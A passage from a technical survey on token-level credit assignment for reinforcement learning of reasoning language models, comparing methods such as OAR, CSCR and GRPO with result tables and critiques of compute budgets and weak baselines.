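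In the running example, changing the sign error would probably have little effect on the answer, because the correction after it contains the right equation, so the error would get a small positive weight. In a failed trace that builds on the error, the error could have more influence and so get a larger penalty. But OAR-P keeps the later text fixed, so it may underrate an early step whose result the model repeats later. It measures which tokens the model relies on when it writes the answer, and these can differ from the tokens that led to the correct reasoning.

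Li and colleagues included a control in which every token got a random weight between 0 and 1. The table gives their average scores, which for the two larger models combine accuracy on single attempts with the chance of success in 32 attempts. The last column gives the time per update relative to GRPO.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Update time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
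| GRPO | 47.8 | 51.3 | 57.3 | 1 |
| Random weights | 47.8 | 51.1 | 56.8 | not given |
| Entropy bonus | 48.9 | 52.5 | 57.9 | not given |
| OAR-G | 49.2 | 53.2 | 59.2 | 1.4 |
| OAR-P | 49.7 | 53.7 | 59.5 | 4.2 |

Random weights did almost as well as uniform ones. This makes sense, because weights unrelated to the text add noise without changing the direction of the average update. The control shows that uneven weights alone aren't enough to improve on GRPO. These models also tolerated a lot of noise in individual token weights, which is some evidence against the view that such noise is their main limitation.

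OAR's gains of about 2 points are therefore more likely to come from how it selects tokens. To check that selection, Li and colleagues took 500 traces, replaced individual tokens with the model's second choice, and let the model write a new ending. Compared with entropy, OAR's scores identified more of the tokens whose replacement changed whether the answer was right, and OAR-P identified the most.

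However, the method needs careful settings, because emphasizing the right tokens too strongly can be worse than treating all tokens alike. On MATH-500, GRPO scored 75.8%, while OAR-G scored 78.1% with the threshold at 0.3 and 74.2% with it at 0.7. A version that only lowered weights scored 70.1%, and one that only raised them became unstable and scored 61.3%.

### Tokens that react to the verdict

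He, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, tested another possible source of token credit. They took a finished trace and recomputed each token's probability after adding a message to the prompt. One message said the answer was right and strongly praised the reasoning, while the other said it was wrong and condemned the reasoning just as strongly. If the model could distinguish its good steps from its bad ones, the two messages should move the probabilities of many tokens in opposite directions.

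This rarely happened. Between 82% and 85% of tokens hardly reacted to either message, and among those that reacted to both, 91–96% moved in the same direction. The tokens that reacted most were words like "But", "So", "Wait" and "Therefore". Numbers and mathematical symbols were mostly stable.

He and colleagues concluded that tokens with a strong reaction are replaceable wording rather than useful reasoning. Their method, CSCR, lowers the weight of these tokens by up to 20% and rescales the rest. A token whose log-probability changes by 0.15 under one of the messages keeps 87% of its weight before rescaling. In the running example, the "No" that opens the correction would probably lose some weight, while "+6" would probably keep its weight.

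The traces averaged about 10,000 tokens, much longer than in most of the other experiments. The table gives average accuracy on five competition benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | CSCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.7% | 49.0% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.6% | 71.2% | 73.3% |

CSCR beat GRPO by 4.7 and 2.1 points. The larger gains that the paper prints beside its results are over the untrained models. GRPO improved those models by only 1.3 and 1.6 points in the same 300 updates, and a different learning rate or longer training might have narrowed the difference. CSCR also computes the probabilities of every trace under both messages, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote longer traces during training with CSCR than with GRPO.

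Raising the weight of the same tokens by up to 20% also beat GRPO, although lowering it worked better. Because both changes helped, the improvement can't come entirely from identifying tokens that deserve less credit. A random-weight control like Li and colleagues' would show how much comes from the choice of tokens. Lowering the weights by up to 50% or 100% made training collapse.

In another experiment, He and colleagues told the model the known answer and measured how each token's probability changed. When the change was strong, they used it to decide whether to reward or penalize the token. This reversed the sign of GRPO's weight for 1.5% to 5% of tokens. Every version collapsed within about 30 updates, and the models ended up repeating words such as "the" and "but". The errors of uniform credit tend to cancel across traces, but these reversals consistently favoured the same words.

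### Which alternative each method considers

OAR and CSCR measure different things, so their gains can both be real. OAR gives more weight to tokens that have a large effect on the model's answer, while CSCR gives less weight to tokens that change a lot in response to a message about the answer. A number in a calculation can have a large effect on the answer and barely change in response to praise, so both methods would favour it.

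The sharper conflict is between CSCR and entropy. Words such as "Wait" and "But" often appear where the model could continue in several ways, so an entropy-based method would tend to emphasize them. The results may differ because these words are a useful sign that the model is making a decision, but the words that follow contain the decision itself.

Such differences become explicit when a claim about credit names its alternative action, as Zhang requires. Written as a formula, the credit of an action a is

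Δ = E[ R(a) − R(a′) ]

where R(a) is the reward after taking that action and R(a′) is the reward after taking an alternative from the same point. If the alternative comes from the policy itself, and the policy also writes the rest, Δ is the ordinary advantage.

In the running example, the sign error's credit is −0.4 compared with what the policy would write on average. Compared with avoiding the error, it is 0.1 − 0.6, or −0.5. The methods in this section differ in the same way:

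| Method | Comparison | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| VinePPO | The policy's average continuation before the step | The chance of a right answer |
| GRPO-VPS | The same trace before the segment | The probability of giving the right answer immediately |
| OAR-P | A padding token in the same place, with the later text fixed | The probabilities of possible answers |
| CSCR | The same token after a message about the answer | The token's own probability |
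| RECAP's dependency scores | None | How much the later steps appear to rely on the step |

Only VinePPO estimates the advantage in the policy gradient. Zhang classifies signals from critics, PRMs and language model judges as proxies unless researchers check them against actual continuations, as Li and colleagues did for OAR. Restarting a model by feeding its text back doesn't exactly restore the state it was in when it first wrote the text, which can add a little noise to the estimates.

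A proxy can be useful without equaling the advantage. But once the weights depend on the token itself or on what comes after it, the proof that uniform credit gives the right average update no longer applies. Weights that improve accuracy in an experiment may still assign credit incorrectly.

### Equal updates, unequal budgets

Most of these experiments give each method the same number of traces or updates and don't count the computation used to assign credit. They can therefore test whether the new weights contain useful information, but not whether a developer should use that computation to train ordinary GRPO on more traces instead. OAR-G, for example, makes each update take 40% longer, and GRPO could use that time for additional updates.

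Zhang's survey covers 69 papers on credit assignment up to July 2026 and examines in detail how 42 of them report their comparisons. Only one of the 15 reasoning papers among those 42 repeated its training runs. Many of the gains described above are between 1 and 3 points, and part of such a gain could come from the random seed. Sampling more answers from one trained model, as RECAP's evaluation does, measures that model more precisely but doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs.

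The survey finds no systematic answer to whether a fixed amount of compute is better used for more traces with uniform credit or fewer traces with finer credit. Zhang expects finer credit to become more worthwhile as traces get longer. That is plausible because noise from other steps grows with length, but restarting also takes more compute. Methods that need only an extra pass over the finished trace, such as GRPO-VPS and OAR-G, avoid most of this compute.

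Qian and colleagues' experiment comes closer to testing the question. With Nemotron-3-Nano, estimating each trace's reward from new endings helped far more than sampling eight times as many traces. But their method still gave every token in a trace the same weight, so it improved the estimate of the whole trace's quality without assigning credit to steps.

A gain over GRPO also means less when the GRPO baseline is weak. When Zhou and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO lowered the model's accuracy on three of the four benchmarks. On AIME 2024, RECAP beat GRPO by 5.0 points but the original model by only 0.4. Two methods that adjust the reward for trace length, DDCA and LEASH, were slightly more accurate than RECAP on that test, though they used more tokens. Sullivan and Koller's λ-GRPO was also compared with a weak baseline.

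The evidence also comes from fairly small models. The DASH experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters, and those on VinePPO, GRPO-VPS, RECAP, OAR and CSCR used smaller ones. DeepSeek's unsuccessful trials of PRMs are more relevant to large-scale training, but DeepSeek published no figures from them, so it's unclear how much step-specific credit would have improved accuracy or how much compute it would have required.
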